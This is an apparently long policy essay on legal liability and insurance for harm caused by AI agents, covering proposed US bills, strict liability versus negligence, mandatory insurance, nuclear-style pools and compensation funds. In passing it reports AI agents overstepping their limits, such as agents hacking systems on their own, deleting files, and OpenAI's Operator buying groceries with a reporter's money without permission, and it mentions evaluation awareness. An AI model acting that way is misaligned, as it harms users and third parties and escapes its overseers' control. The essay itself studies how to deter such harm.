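The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley announced in September 2025, would create four kinds of claim against developers. Only the claim for a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" is strict. Once a claimant proves such a defect, taking all possible care is no defense. But the bill does not define a defective condition, so courts might weigh risks against benefits and consider how often the agent fails. For claims about missing warnings, the claimant must prove that the developer knew of the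 risk or should have foreseen it given the scientific knowledge of the time. Under the EU directive, the manufacturer bears the burden of proof on this development-risk issue.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced on October 1, 2026, would amend the main federal hacking law to impose liability based on fault rather than strict liability. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it failed to take reasonable measures against hacking and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. Frontier developers publish their models' hacking scores, so they could hardly deny knowing about this ability. They would argue about whether their safeguards were reasonable, as in any negligence case.

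Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct), released as a discussion draft on October 7, 2026, according to Targeted News Service, goes further. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. The draft is strict in that respect. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would also make it easier for third parties to sue. This matters because the people an agent attacks usually have no contract with its developer.

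### Relying on existing law

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame somebody else. The law does not change what the claimant has to prove, so a developer that took reasonable care still wins a negligence case.

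The Trump administration wants to rely heavily on existing liability law to regulate AI. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, consider liability law more effective than new rules. In September 2026 Bessent told Congress that creators should be "liable for what they build and generate". Taken literally, his statement describes strict liability, which American law now applies to AI companies only in limited circumstances. Eastland reports that Trump has also said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand.

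The White House also obtained a commitment to safety values, which AI executives signed on September 29 and Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). An injured person could not enforce a purely moral obligation in court.

Existing law has gaps even where the damage is obvious. The main federal hacking law requires intent, which prosecutors can hardly prove when an agent launched an attack on its own that nobody at the company wanted. Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three changes to hold companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

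Roll Call reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing on September 30 that state tort law is flexible enough to apply to AI and that the Federal Trade Commission could use its power over unfair and deceptive practices. But he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Courts can adapt negligence to new technology case by case, but that takes years, and a developer that took reasonable care would still not have to pay.

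### Causation, lost benefits and double insurance

Strict liability does not help a victim who cannot show which system did the damage. In the running example, a precaution priced at $20 million saves the developer $25 million in liability if every victim can trace the harm to the developer's agent. If only 60% can, the saving falls to $15 million and the precaution is no longer worth buying. At least 80% of the harm must be traceable for strict liability to give the developer a financial reason to buy it.

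In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil expects the harms of AI to be fairly concentrated and traceable to particular systems and companies. That is plausible when one agent deletes files in an account that keeps records, but less so when agents from several companies work together or an attacker runs a downloaded model on private hardware. The difficulty of tracing harm is a reason to require logs, but not to prefer negligence to strict liability, because a negligence claimant has to prove causation too.

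Another objection is that developers do not capture all the benefits of their products. Suppose an agent does $20 million of useful work a year and causes $15 million of harm. If the developer earns only $12 million, it loses $3 million under strict liability and withdraws the agent, even though the agent's benefits exceed its harm by $5 million.

The developer can partly meet this objection by raising its prices. If customers receive the other $8 million of value, they should be willing to pay $3 million more to keep the agent. The objection is stronger when the benefits go to people who pay nothing, as when an agent makes a scientific discovery that anyone can use. A government could then subsidize the research directly instead of freeing the developer from liability, which is a subsidy that grows with the harm the agent does.

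Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could leave people worse off even if it made AI safer, because the added insurance cost might exceed the safety benefit. Many victims already have insurance, such as health insurance. If the developer must also insure against the same injuries, consumers pay for both policies, the second through higher prices.

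In the running example at full scale, the precaution costs $20 million and prevents $25 million of harm, a net benefit of $5 million. Under strict liability, victims would claim the remaining $25 million from the developer. If settling those claims cost over $5 million more than having the victims' own insurers cover the losses, the extra cost would wipe out the net benefit. That threshold is 20 cents per dollar of damages, which legal fees alone can easily exceed.

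Geistfeld's argument is strongest for ordinary injuries to well-insured people. It is weaker for a small business that loses its data and has no cyber insurance, or for strangers who never bought the product and gain nothing from the lower price that a negligence rule allows. A victim's insurer can often recover its payout from the developer. This reduces double payment and makes the developer bear the cost, but the victim's insurer and the developer's insurer then spend money on disputes with each other.

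### Harm too large for anyone to pay

No court can make a company pay for a disaster that bankrupts it or destroys the legal system. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil calls such harms "practically non-compensable". They include human extinction and smaller catastrophes that no plausible insurance policy would cover, such as a million deaths.

If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 million a year. But a developer worth $10 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 million a year. Strict liability would give the developer far too little reason to be careful, because it is judgment-proof for nearly all of the damage.

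In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a risk of uninsurable harm. Suppose the weakness that could cause the disaster also leads to 20 minor break-ins a year. If courts added $5 million to the damages for each one, the developer would expect to pay an extra $100 million a year, which matches the expected harm of the disaster. It could reduce that amount by repairing the weakness. Awards would be highest where preventing the small harm would also do most to prevent the large one. A court might therefore award large punitive damages for an attack on a stranger's server, but probably none for a deleted photo album.

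American law would have to change for this to work, because courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would drop that requirement. The constitutional limits on punitive damages are a harder obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards more than nine times the victim's compensation would satisfy due process. If a break-in causes $50,000 of harm, that suggests a limit of about $450,000, far below the $5 million in the example. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit. Weil's proposal would charge the developer for a risk that falls mostly on such people, although it would not punish past harm to them.

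The proposal also requires an estimate of the catastrophic risk. If the chance of disaster is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, the right award per break-in falls from $5 million to $50,000. No test can reliably distinguish those probabilities, so the jury setting damages would face the uncertainty that strict liability had kept out of court. Still, a rough estimate may be better than treating the uninsurable part of the risk as zero. A developer would also have more reason to hide minor break-ins if each could cost it millions. Punitive damages also cannot help if a catastrophe comes without smaller failures first.

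Weil (2024) argues in *The Limits of Liability* that liability would also do little to restrain a government that used dangerous AI systems or took over the companies that make them. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, and officials respond more to political pressure than to the prospect of paying damages.

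## Mandatory insurance and other financial guarantees

A developer that owes more than it owns cannot pay the difference, whatever a court orders. Suppose it has assets *A* and a yearly probability *p* of causing harm *H*. The expected cost to society is *pH*, but the developer expects to pay only

*p* × min(*A*, *H*),

where min(*A*, *H*) is the smaller of the two amounts.

If a developer with $2 billion to lose has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, the expected cost is $10 million a year for society and $2 million for the developer. A precaution that removed the risk for $5 million a year would leave society $5 million better off each year but the developer $3 million worse off, so the developer would refuse it. The precaution would save money only for a developer with more than $5 billion to lose.

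### What compulsory cover changes

Suppose the law requires the developer to carry $10 billion of liability insurance, and insurers set premiums equal to expected losses. The premium is $10 million a year without the precaution and nothing with it. The developer now saves $10 million by spending $5 million, so it takes the precaution. It still could not pay for the disaster, but the premium makes it pay for the risk each year while it is solvent.

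Mandatory insurance encourages the developer to take the precaution only if doing so lowers the premium. An insurer that cannot tell whether the developer has taken it will charge $10 million either way, so the developer will save nothing by being careful. The mandate then weakens the developer's incentive to be careful, because the insurer also covers the $2 billion that the developer used to have at stake. Economists call this moral hazard. In the example, the discount has to exceed $5 million, or half the premium, to make the precaution worthwhile.

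Michigan once used a state fund to pay for cleaning up leaks from underground fuel tanks, and the fund's charges did not reflect how likely a tank was to leak. Yin, Kunreuther and White found in 2011 that costly leaks became more than 20% less frequent after the state ended the program and owners turned to private insurers, who gave them a financial reason to replace bad tanks.

The amount of required coverage also matters. If the policy pays the first part of a loss and the developer's own $2 billion remains at risk for the rest, the two must total more than $5 billion for the developer to take the precaution, so the mandate must exceed $3 billion.

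A law could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets or to post a bond. This puts the developer's own money at stake, so nobody has to verify its precautions, but the developer has to find that money. After Texas required oil and gas producers to provide such guarantees, small producers' environmental records improved substantially, and much of their production moved to larger companies with better records (Boomhower 2019).

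Economists disagree about whether it is better to require companies to hold assets or to buy insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that holding assets may work better when a company mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance may work better when the company mainly controls how bad the accident gets. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents, though AIUC did not fund the research.

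### How insurers price doubt

An insurer can account for uncertainty in the premium, whereas a court has to decide whether a hedged finding is good enough. If the agent in the running example is equally likely to cause $5 million or $50 million of harm a year, the insurer can initially charge the average, $27.5 million, plus its costs. It can then tell from the first year's claims which figure is right and adjust the premium.

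An insurer cannot learn this way about a disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, so it has to work out how the disaster might happen and how likely each step is. Nuclear insurers did this rather well. According to Trout, a 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation, while the government's main safety study had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

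Insurers then add a margin for ambiguity. When several of them estimate the same unfamiliar risk, the one with the lowest estimate tends to win the business, and that estimate is probably too low. Insurers who are aware of this problem charge more when they are unsure. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects cover for AI catastrophes to cost 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. The fair price in the example above was 0.1%, so a 6% rate would be 60 times the expected loss.

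Such a margin makes the developer pay for uncertainty as well as for the harm it expects to cause, which can encourage better testing. If better tests persuaded an insurer to lower its rate from 6% to 3% on a $300 million policy, the developer would save $9 million a year and should be willing to spend up to that much on the tests.

Insurers can also refuse cover unless the client takes certain precautions. Cyber insurers, for example, often require multi-factor authentication. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers US reactors, employs nuclear engineers to inspect each plant and adds a surcharge for plants that score badly. When none of these methods makes a risk acceptable, insurers exclude it. Ordinary business policies almost always exclude acts of war, nuclear accidents and failures of critical infrastructure.

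### When insurance makes companies safer

Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer prevents more harm than moral hazard adds. Trout argues that this is most likely where a company's own incentives are badly distorted and the insurer's are better. Insurers can do little to improve incentives around ordinary product failures, because customers already leave a developer whose agent keeps making mistakes. That pressure is weaker for catastrophes, which may injure people who were never customers.

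*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) treated judgment-proofness as a central reason to make frontier developers buy insurance. In the 2025 analysis, Trout was surprised to find that other distortions matter at least as much. Commercial insurers will cover at most about $20 billion for any one company, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each pay that themselves. Many AI startups could not, although the largest startups have grown enormously since Trout collected the figures in mid-2025. A loss of hundreds of billions might ruin even the four big companies, but nobody sells a policy that large. Insurance therefore mainly corrects judgment-proofness among smaller developers.

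Trout is more worried about the race for market share. Developers also underinvest in safety research that rivals can copy, and their founders tend to be overconfident. An insurer earns little or nothing extra if its client releases a model a month early, but it pays if the model causes a disaster.

Insurers in other industries have not always used their influence well. American car insurers jointly funded an institute whose crash tests have shaped vehicle design, and drivers who let insurers monitor them became 30% safer. Yet other research that Trout cites found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance. Cyber insurers have made money, paying out only 32.4% of their premiums in 2017 despite the costly NotPetya attack. But Schwarcz and Wolff, critics whom Trout discusses, found that these insurers did little to make clients more secure and helped them hire lawyers who kept damaging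 information hidden.

A liability insurer can cut its costs by preventing harm or by making blame harder to prove. Insurers have less to gain from hiding carelessness under strict liability, which is one reason Trout prefers to combine it with insurance. Under negligence, a single insurer covering the whole industry might resist better safety practices, because those practices would raise the standard of care that courts apply to all its clients.

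Insurers also fail when they have not thought of a risk. Before September 11, 2001, they included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover for O'Hare Airport in Chicago then rose more than 275-fold. Life insurers had modeled pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, but many business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Trout observes that governments and markets did not foresee these events either. An insurer that has read about evaluation awareness can add a margin for it, but it cannot add one for a failure nobody has imagined.

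A mandate's benefits would depend on its details. Trout expects little from a broad one that required many developers and deployers to carry about $100 million each in coverage, because insurers would spend little effort on each client and exclude catastrophes where they could. The biggest developers would use captives, which are insurers that cover only the firm that owns them and so have no reason to challenge its decisions.

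Trout recommends requiring a few frontier developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes from a financially strong outside insurer. With so much money at risk on so few clients, the insurer would have reason to inspect each one closely. In the opening example, $2 billion of cover would raise the developer's stake to only $4 million a year, too little to make it buy the $5 million precaution. But the insurer could make the precaution a condition of the policy.

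### Insurers' retreat in 2026

Most business policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, which insurers call silent cover. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes) reports that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from conventional policies not designed to cover them. The figure comes from GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 AIUC study whose co-authors include researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI.

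Insurers are now removing this cover, as CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes. More than 60 American insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026, and state commissioners approved over 80% of insurers' requests. W.R. Berkley's wording bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover just because the complaint mentions AI. Some insurers may never use their exclusions; AIG, for example, has obtained permission but says it has no current plans to use them.

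Insurers have retreated partly because they cannot see which models their clients use or how carefully they use them. They also lack a reliable loss history, which AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* calls the core challenge. The losses so far range from 812 Canadian dollars, over an Air Canada chatbot's false advice, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Past claims would be an uncertain guide anyway, because developers replace their models every few months. An insurer can still base premiums on how much work an agent does. This crude method would not reward a safer agent, but it would discourage tasks worth less than the harm they risk.

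Losses are harder to insure when they hit many clients at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the yearly total will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. If all the clients use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer now needs 50 times as much in reserve. Adding clients doesn't reduce this risk if they all depend on the same few models.

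CSIS reports that the Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's think tank, tested generative AI against nine standard criteria of insurability. Generative AI failed three outright, including those on the maximum possible loss and on what insurers can find out about their clients. In an accompanying survey, over 90% of companies' insurance decision-makers said they needed cover for AI.

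Specialists are beginning to meet this demand on a small scale. Armilla covers hallucinations and poor performance up to $25 million per client, and AIUC offers up to $50 million in cover to clients that pass its certification, with outside evaluations every quarter. Munich Re pays if an AI system falls below an agreed level of accuracy. AXA XL has added AI cover to its cyber policies, but only for companies that develop or run their own generative models, which excludes a small business that uses ChatGPT.

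A $50 million limit would just cover the worst year consistent with the 3,000 clean tests of the agent in the running example. Deployers may need this coverage because developers' standard contracts usually cap what they owe a customer at the fees paid in the last 12 months. A deployer that paid $2 million in fees over that period and owed the agent's victims $50 million would have to find at least $48 million elsewhere. The contract does not stop the victims from suing the developer directly, but they would have to prove that it was liable.

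AI developers have little insurance relative to their size. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover for new AI risks, and Anthropic agreed to pay its copyright settlement from its own funds. CSIS argues that for many businesses, being unable to insure an activity amounts to a ban on it. This is plausible for a small supplier whose customers require proof of insurance, but OpenAI still operates while facing claims far above its cover.

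Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, quoted by CSIS, expect fears about AI coverage to prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and they expect a specialist market to grow as it did for cyber risks. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. To speed up the process for AI, CSIS proposes that governments license private verifiers like those in California's SB 813. The idea came from Fathom, which funded the CSIS report.

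### The nuclear precedent

In the 1950s, private insurers would not fully cover nuclear power plants at a price utilities could afford. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which requires plant operators to carry insurance and caps what they owe the public after an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025.

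| Layer | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Primary cover | $500 million per site | Private insurers, out of yearly premiums |
| Industry pool | Up to about $158 million per reactor, $15 billion in all | All reactor owners, after the accident |
| Surcharge | Up to about $7.9 million more per reactor | All reactor owners, after the accident |
| Anything further | Not fixed | Congress decides whether to provide relief |

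With 95 reactors in the pool, the first three layers total slightly more than $16 billion. The average annual premium for a single-reactor site is about $1.1 million, or 0.22% of the limit. The rates Trout expects for AI catastrophes are 27 to 45 times as high per dollar of cover.

The system's main test was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the primary cover then available, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. No American nuclear accident has required payments from the industry pool.

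The pool makes each operator depend on all the others. It divides the excess damages equally among all large reactors, so a careful owner pays as much as the one that had the accident (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Without monitoring, this would encourage carelessness, but American Nuclear Insurers inspects the plants, and after Three Mile Island the industry founded its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored safety warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the NRC, which led to the dismissal of two top executives (Trout, 2024).

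Critics consider the cap a hidden subsidy because operators do not pay for damage above $16 billion. In 2016, Japan's government estimated that the Fukushima disaster would cost about ¥21.5 trillion (then roughly $190 billion), including cleanup and dismantling the plant. For a $100 billion accident, the subsidy would be $84 billion times the yearly chance of such an accident. That is $8.4 million a year per reactor if the chance is 1 in 10,000, and $84,000 if it is 1 in a million.

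Published estimates vary almost as widely. Dubin and Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year in 1990, Heyes and Liston-Heyes corrected this to about $2.3 million in 1998, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008. Defenders of the cap can add that a bankrupt utility would not have paid damages above the cap anyway, so only the damages that the owner could have paid from its own assets count as a subsidy.

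Trout's 2024 paper proposes a similar bargain for AI. Frontier developers alone would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. Their liability would be capped well above what they could pay themselves, and they would have to carry insurance. Trout suggests that raising the cap far beyond $200 billion would probably reduce AI companies' activity without making them more careful.

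The 95 nuclear reactors have known locations and operators, whereas companies have built AI models into millions of business processes. A single faulty model could cause losses in thousands of places, so the law would have to specify which losses belong to the same accident. Tran expects disputes over what counts as an insurable AI incident. Without a clear definition, victims and insurers could argue for years over whether the special rules apply.

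### Losses that no insurer will cover

Several arrangements could pay for losses above the limits of commercial insurance.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who monitors | What triggers payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint residual liability | Other frontier developers | The same rivals | Damages beyond the responsible developer's means, or above a set sum |
| Mutual insurer | Member developers, through premiums and later contributions | The mutual's staff and fellow members | A member's liability for an insured event |
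| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, who lose their money | Mostly risk modelers, before the sale | An event defined in the bond |
| Government backstop | Taxpayers, unless the state charges the industry | Regulators, and private insurers in the lower layers | Official certification and losses above a threshold |

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes joint residual liability, under which the other frontier developers pay what the responsible one cannot. A formula based on computing power, model size and AI revenue would set their shares. In the opening example, $8 billion of the $10 billion loss would remain unpaid. Four equally risky rivals would each owe $2 billion, so each would expect to pay $2 million a year.

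Those rivals now have a reason to care about the $5 million precaution. The developer will contribute the $2 million it would save, so the rivals must pay the remaining $3 million to avoid an expected loss of $8 million. No single rival would spend $3 million to save $2 million, so at least two must agree. They must also know that the precaution is missing, and a developer may not want competitors examining its systems. Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate on safety.

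To limit moral hazard, the other developers would normally pay only after the responsible one had exhausted its assets. Friedman would consider exceptions if that developer's collapse might be dangerous, for example because someone less scrupulous could buy its technology. Even the whole industry could not pay for the worst disasters; Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

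A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders. Trout finds that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals, because the members keep what they save by preventing losses. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual that would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pay for shared safety research. Lawsuits seldom produce such lessons from incidents, since most settle without an expert investigation.

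A mutual of frontier developers would have very few members to share the risk. If five members each paid a fair premium of $10 million a year, they would need 200 years to cover one $10 billion loss. The mutual would have to buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, or demand more money from members after a disaster. In the second case it would work much like joint residual liability, but with a permanent staff to inspect the members. The members might also go easy on one another. If the developers failed to organize a mutual, Trout proposes that the state force commercial insurers into a joint pool, which would probably charge more.

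Investors in catastrophe bonds put up money in advance and earn interest, but lose some or all of their investment if a specified disaster occurs. Alphabet has used these bonds for earthquake insurance. Because the money is already set aside, payment doesn't depend on whether the payer is solvent. A seismometer reading can determine whether an earthquake bond pays, but there is no equivalent measurement for AI. An AI bond might have to depend on proven losses, which could take years to establish, or on an official finding that a model caused the disaster.

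Investors also like these bonds because earthquakes have little effect on the stock market. An AI catastrophe might cause losses on the bonds and a sharp fall in technology shares at the same time. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* cites AIUC's estimate that such a catastrophe could cause $100 billion in direct damage, but trillions in wider economic losses if insurers, businesses and investors all pulled back. Investors would probably demand a high return for that risk, and they would have no practical way to make a developer more careful after buying the bond.

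Governments can spread losses over more people than any insurer can. Under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, once the Treasury secretary certifies an attack, insurers pay a first portion of the losses and the government covers 80% of the rest, up to an overall limit. Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection. According to CSIS, AIUC warns in a study that the arrangement works as a subsidy and has encouraged carelessness. The study instead outlines a version of the nuclear system, with about $500 million of private cover, an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars, and government cover for losses above that.

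A government could also charge developers for financial protection according to their risk. This would give them a reason to be careful even about disasters too large for any private insurer to cover, but officials would have to estimate the risk with no better evidence than insurers have. A flat charge would be simpler but would not improve safety.

### Whether to make insurance compulsory

As of early December 2026, no jurisdiction is known to require AI developers to insure against the harm their models cause. In 2020, the European Parliament asked for compulsory insurance for high-risk AI, but neither the AI Act nor the new product liability directive includes it. Four Chinese government bodies issued guidelines in March 2026 that promote AI insurance without making developers buy it. Rules do exist for some uses of AI, such as California's requirement that companies testing driverless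 cars on public roads show they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds.

LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends compulsory insurance for certain AI applications, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for a mandate modeled on the one for nuclear power. Any such mandate may shut out small firms or require a policy that no insurer will sell.

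At the rates Trout expects, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, more than the annualized revenue of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, in mid-2025. To address this, Trout proposes limiting the mandate to the few companies at the frontier, or letting the required amount rise with a company's activity. But an exemption based on size alone would excuse small developers that could cause a $10 billion disaster, and they need insurance most. An exemption for models that cannot plausibly cause such a disaster would make more sense, though somebody would have to decide which models qualify.

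If no insurer will sell the cover that a law requires, the mandate amounts to a ban on the activity. Trout believes that insurers would offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for AI at a steep price, but probably not much more than $500 million. The nuclear law avoids this problem by setting the primary cover required for large reactors at the maximum that private insurers offer, as its text on OpenJurist shows. A similar rule for AI would require only as much cover as insurers were willing to sell.

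Such a rule would achieve little by itself at today's coverage limits. With $300 million of cover, about what OpenAI reportedly has, the developer in the opening example would have $2.3 billion at stake and would still save money by refusing the $5 million precaution. For money alone to change that decision, an industry pool would have to add at least $2.7 billion more in cover and charge the developer according to the developer's own risk.

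## How the devices combine, support and undercut one another

Most industries that lawmakers consider dangerous face more than one of these devices. A drug company needs approval before it sells a drug, must report side effects afterward, and may still have to compensate patients it harms. The table compares the six devices in their usual forms.

| Device | Who must prove what | Who pays for harm | New information | Uncertainty left untouched |
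|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttable presumption | Claimant proves a basic fact; developer must then disprove the presumed one | Developer, unless it rebuts the presumption | Logs and test records that the developer brings to court | What neither side can find out |
| Safe harbor | Developer proves that it met the conditions | Victims, for the part the law protects | Test reports | Whether the tests could have caught the danger |
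| Provisional approval | Developer satisfies the regulator at each stage | Whoever owes damages under ordinary law | Behavior in limited real use | Rare or delayed failures |
| Duty to monitor and report | Regulator proves that the company broke the duty | Whoever owes damages under ordinary law | Incidents and near misses | Failures that the monitor never catches |
| Strict liability | Claimant proves the harm and its cause | Developer | Records of claims | How likely the next failure is |
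| Mandatory insurance | Claimant proves the claim; developer satisfies the insurer | Insurer, up to the policy limit | Inspections and premiums | Failures nobody has imagined |

Approval and monitoring produce evidence about a system but do not compensate the people it harms. Compensation comes from strict liability and insurance, which produce little evidence until someone is hurt.

### Why use regulation and liability together

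In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell gives two reasons to prefer liability and two to prefer regulation. Companies usually know more about their own risks than regulators do, and courts act only after harm occurs, whereas regulators must supervise everyone. But some companies cannot pay for the harm they cause, and others escape liability because nobody sues them, while a regulator can stop both kinds of company before they hurt anyone.

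Suppose two developers sell similar agents. One agent causes $5 million of harm a year and the other $50 million, and the regulator cannot tell which is which. A $20 million precaution would halve the harm from either. If the regulator requires it of both, they spend $40 million to prevent $27.5 million of harm. Strict liability does better if victims can trace all the harm, because only the developer of the more harmful agent then takes the precaution. That developer saves $25 million in damages, for a net gain of $5 million. But if victims can trace only 60% of the harm, the precaution would save it only $15 million in damages, so neither developer takes it.

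Now suppose the regulator requires only that both developers keep logs, at $1 million each. If the logs raise the traceable share to 90%, the dangerous developer would save $22.5 million by taking the precaution, so it does. Society gains $5 million from the precaution and spends $2 million on logs. The regulator doesn't have to find out which agent is dangerous. Similarly, in Shavell's formal model, the regulator should set a lower standard when liability also applies, because liability leads the riskier companies to exceed that standard.

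The example assumes that each developer knows its own risk. This is less true of AI than of most products, though liability gives the developer a reason to find out.

*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) considers negligence when companies cannot predict how much care a court will demand. Some will take too much care because a little more greatly improves their chance of winning, while others will take too little because more would hardly affect the verdict. A regulatory minimum can correct for too little care, and it should be set below the ideal level. AI developers face a great deal of this uncertainty, since nobody knows whether a court would accept testing a system on 3,000 tasks as reasonable care.

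### Where the devices conflict

Both theories treat regulation as a minimum. If compliance protected developers from lawsuits, they would have no financial reason to exceed a standard that the regulator had deliberately set low. In the example, the dangerous developer would keep its logs and skip the $20 million precaution.

American courts generally treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of care, but not as conclusive proof. Full federal approval of a medical device is an exception. The EU's product liability directive has a narrower exception, for defects that result from obeying a legal requirement. Conditional approval is a poor basis for any such defense. A regulator makes approval conditional because the evidence is incomplete, so a court that treated it as proof of safety would be relying on evidence the regulator had found insufficient.

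Protection for testing works the same way. Full immunity would eliminate the dangerous developer's $22.5 million saving, but protection from punitive damages alone would leave it intact.

Insurance and strict liability support each other. If a startup with $5 million in assets develops an agent that causes $50 million in losses, the victims can collect only a tenth of what they are owed under strict liability. A $50 million insurance policy would cover the full amount. Strict liability in turn makes the policy easier to price, because the insurer has to predict how much harm the agent will do but not how a jury will judge the developer's care.

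Monitoring helps insurers and regulators estimate an agent's failure rate sooner. An agent that performs a million tasks a year handles about 83,000 a month. A monitor that catches 20% of failures would find about 2 a month if the agent fails once in 10,000 tasks, and about 17 if it fails once in 1,000. An insurer could correct its premium after one month instead of waiting a year for claims, and a regulator could use the same figures to decide whether to renew a permit.

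Confidentiality can make incident reports less useful to insurers. California keeps the reports out of the public record, so an insurer has to get the data from its client. Liability policies also commonly forbid clients to admit responsibility without the insurer's consent. A developer that files a frank incident report might therefore endanger its cover, unless the law makes such clauses unenforceable for required reports.

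Strict liability reduces the legal risk of reporting candidly, because victims no longer need the report to prove carelessness. They may still need it to learn whose agent harmed them.

### A proposal to combine three approaches

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggests exploring combinations of liability for harm, immunity in exchange for audits or disclosure, and funds that compensate victims regardless of fault.

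On liability, Haykel suggests a rebuttable presumption. A claimant would show that the injury resulted from a departure from published reliability methods or industry best practices. The developer would then have to prove that it had followed the applicable standards or, if there were none, that it had maintained reasonable safeguards.

Haykel also describes how rules on shared fault can defeat a user's negligence claim. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, claimants who were even 1% at fault recover nothing. Another 33 states bar recovery once the claimant's share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%. In 2025 a reporter logged OpenAI's Operator agent into a grocery account, and it spent $31.43 of the reporter's money on eggs without permission. A Virginia court could find that the reporter was slightly careless to log it in, and award nothing.

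Haykel prefers limited immunity to a complete shield. A law could cap damages or bar only claims by customers who chose to use the agent. The second option makes sense because customers can negotiate a lower price or a warranty, whereas a stranger whose server is attacked by an agent had no chance to bargain.

A no-fault fund would pay victims from contributions by developers. Haykel suggests starting with a pilot, such as one for unauthorized transactions by financial agents, and warns that developers with safe agents may leave a voluntary fund. If the two developers in the example split the fund's costs equally, each would pay $27.5 million a year. The safer developer would do better to leave and pay for its own $5 million of harm. Even if it stayed, the dangerous developer would not spend $20 million on the precaution, because doing so would cut its own contribution by only $12.5 million.

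The federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund is a better model. It pays victims when the responsible company cannot or will not, then tries to recover the money from that company. An AI fund that succeeded in recovering its payments would restore the dangerous developer's $25 million saving. It would need logs to trace the harm, and it would still bear the loss if the developer went bankrupt.

Haykel also raises the possibility of immunity for developers that undergo outside audits and join a compensation fund. Victims would receive at least some compensation, which the RISE Act does not guarantee. But the dangerous developer would again have too little reason to take the precaution unless each developer's contribution depended on its own record.

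### The break-in at Hugging Face

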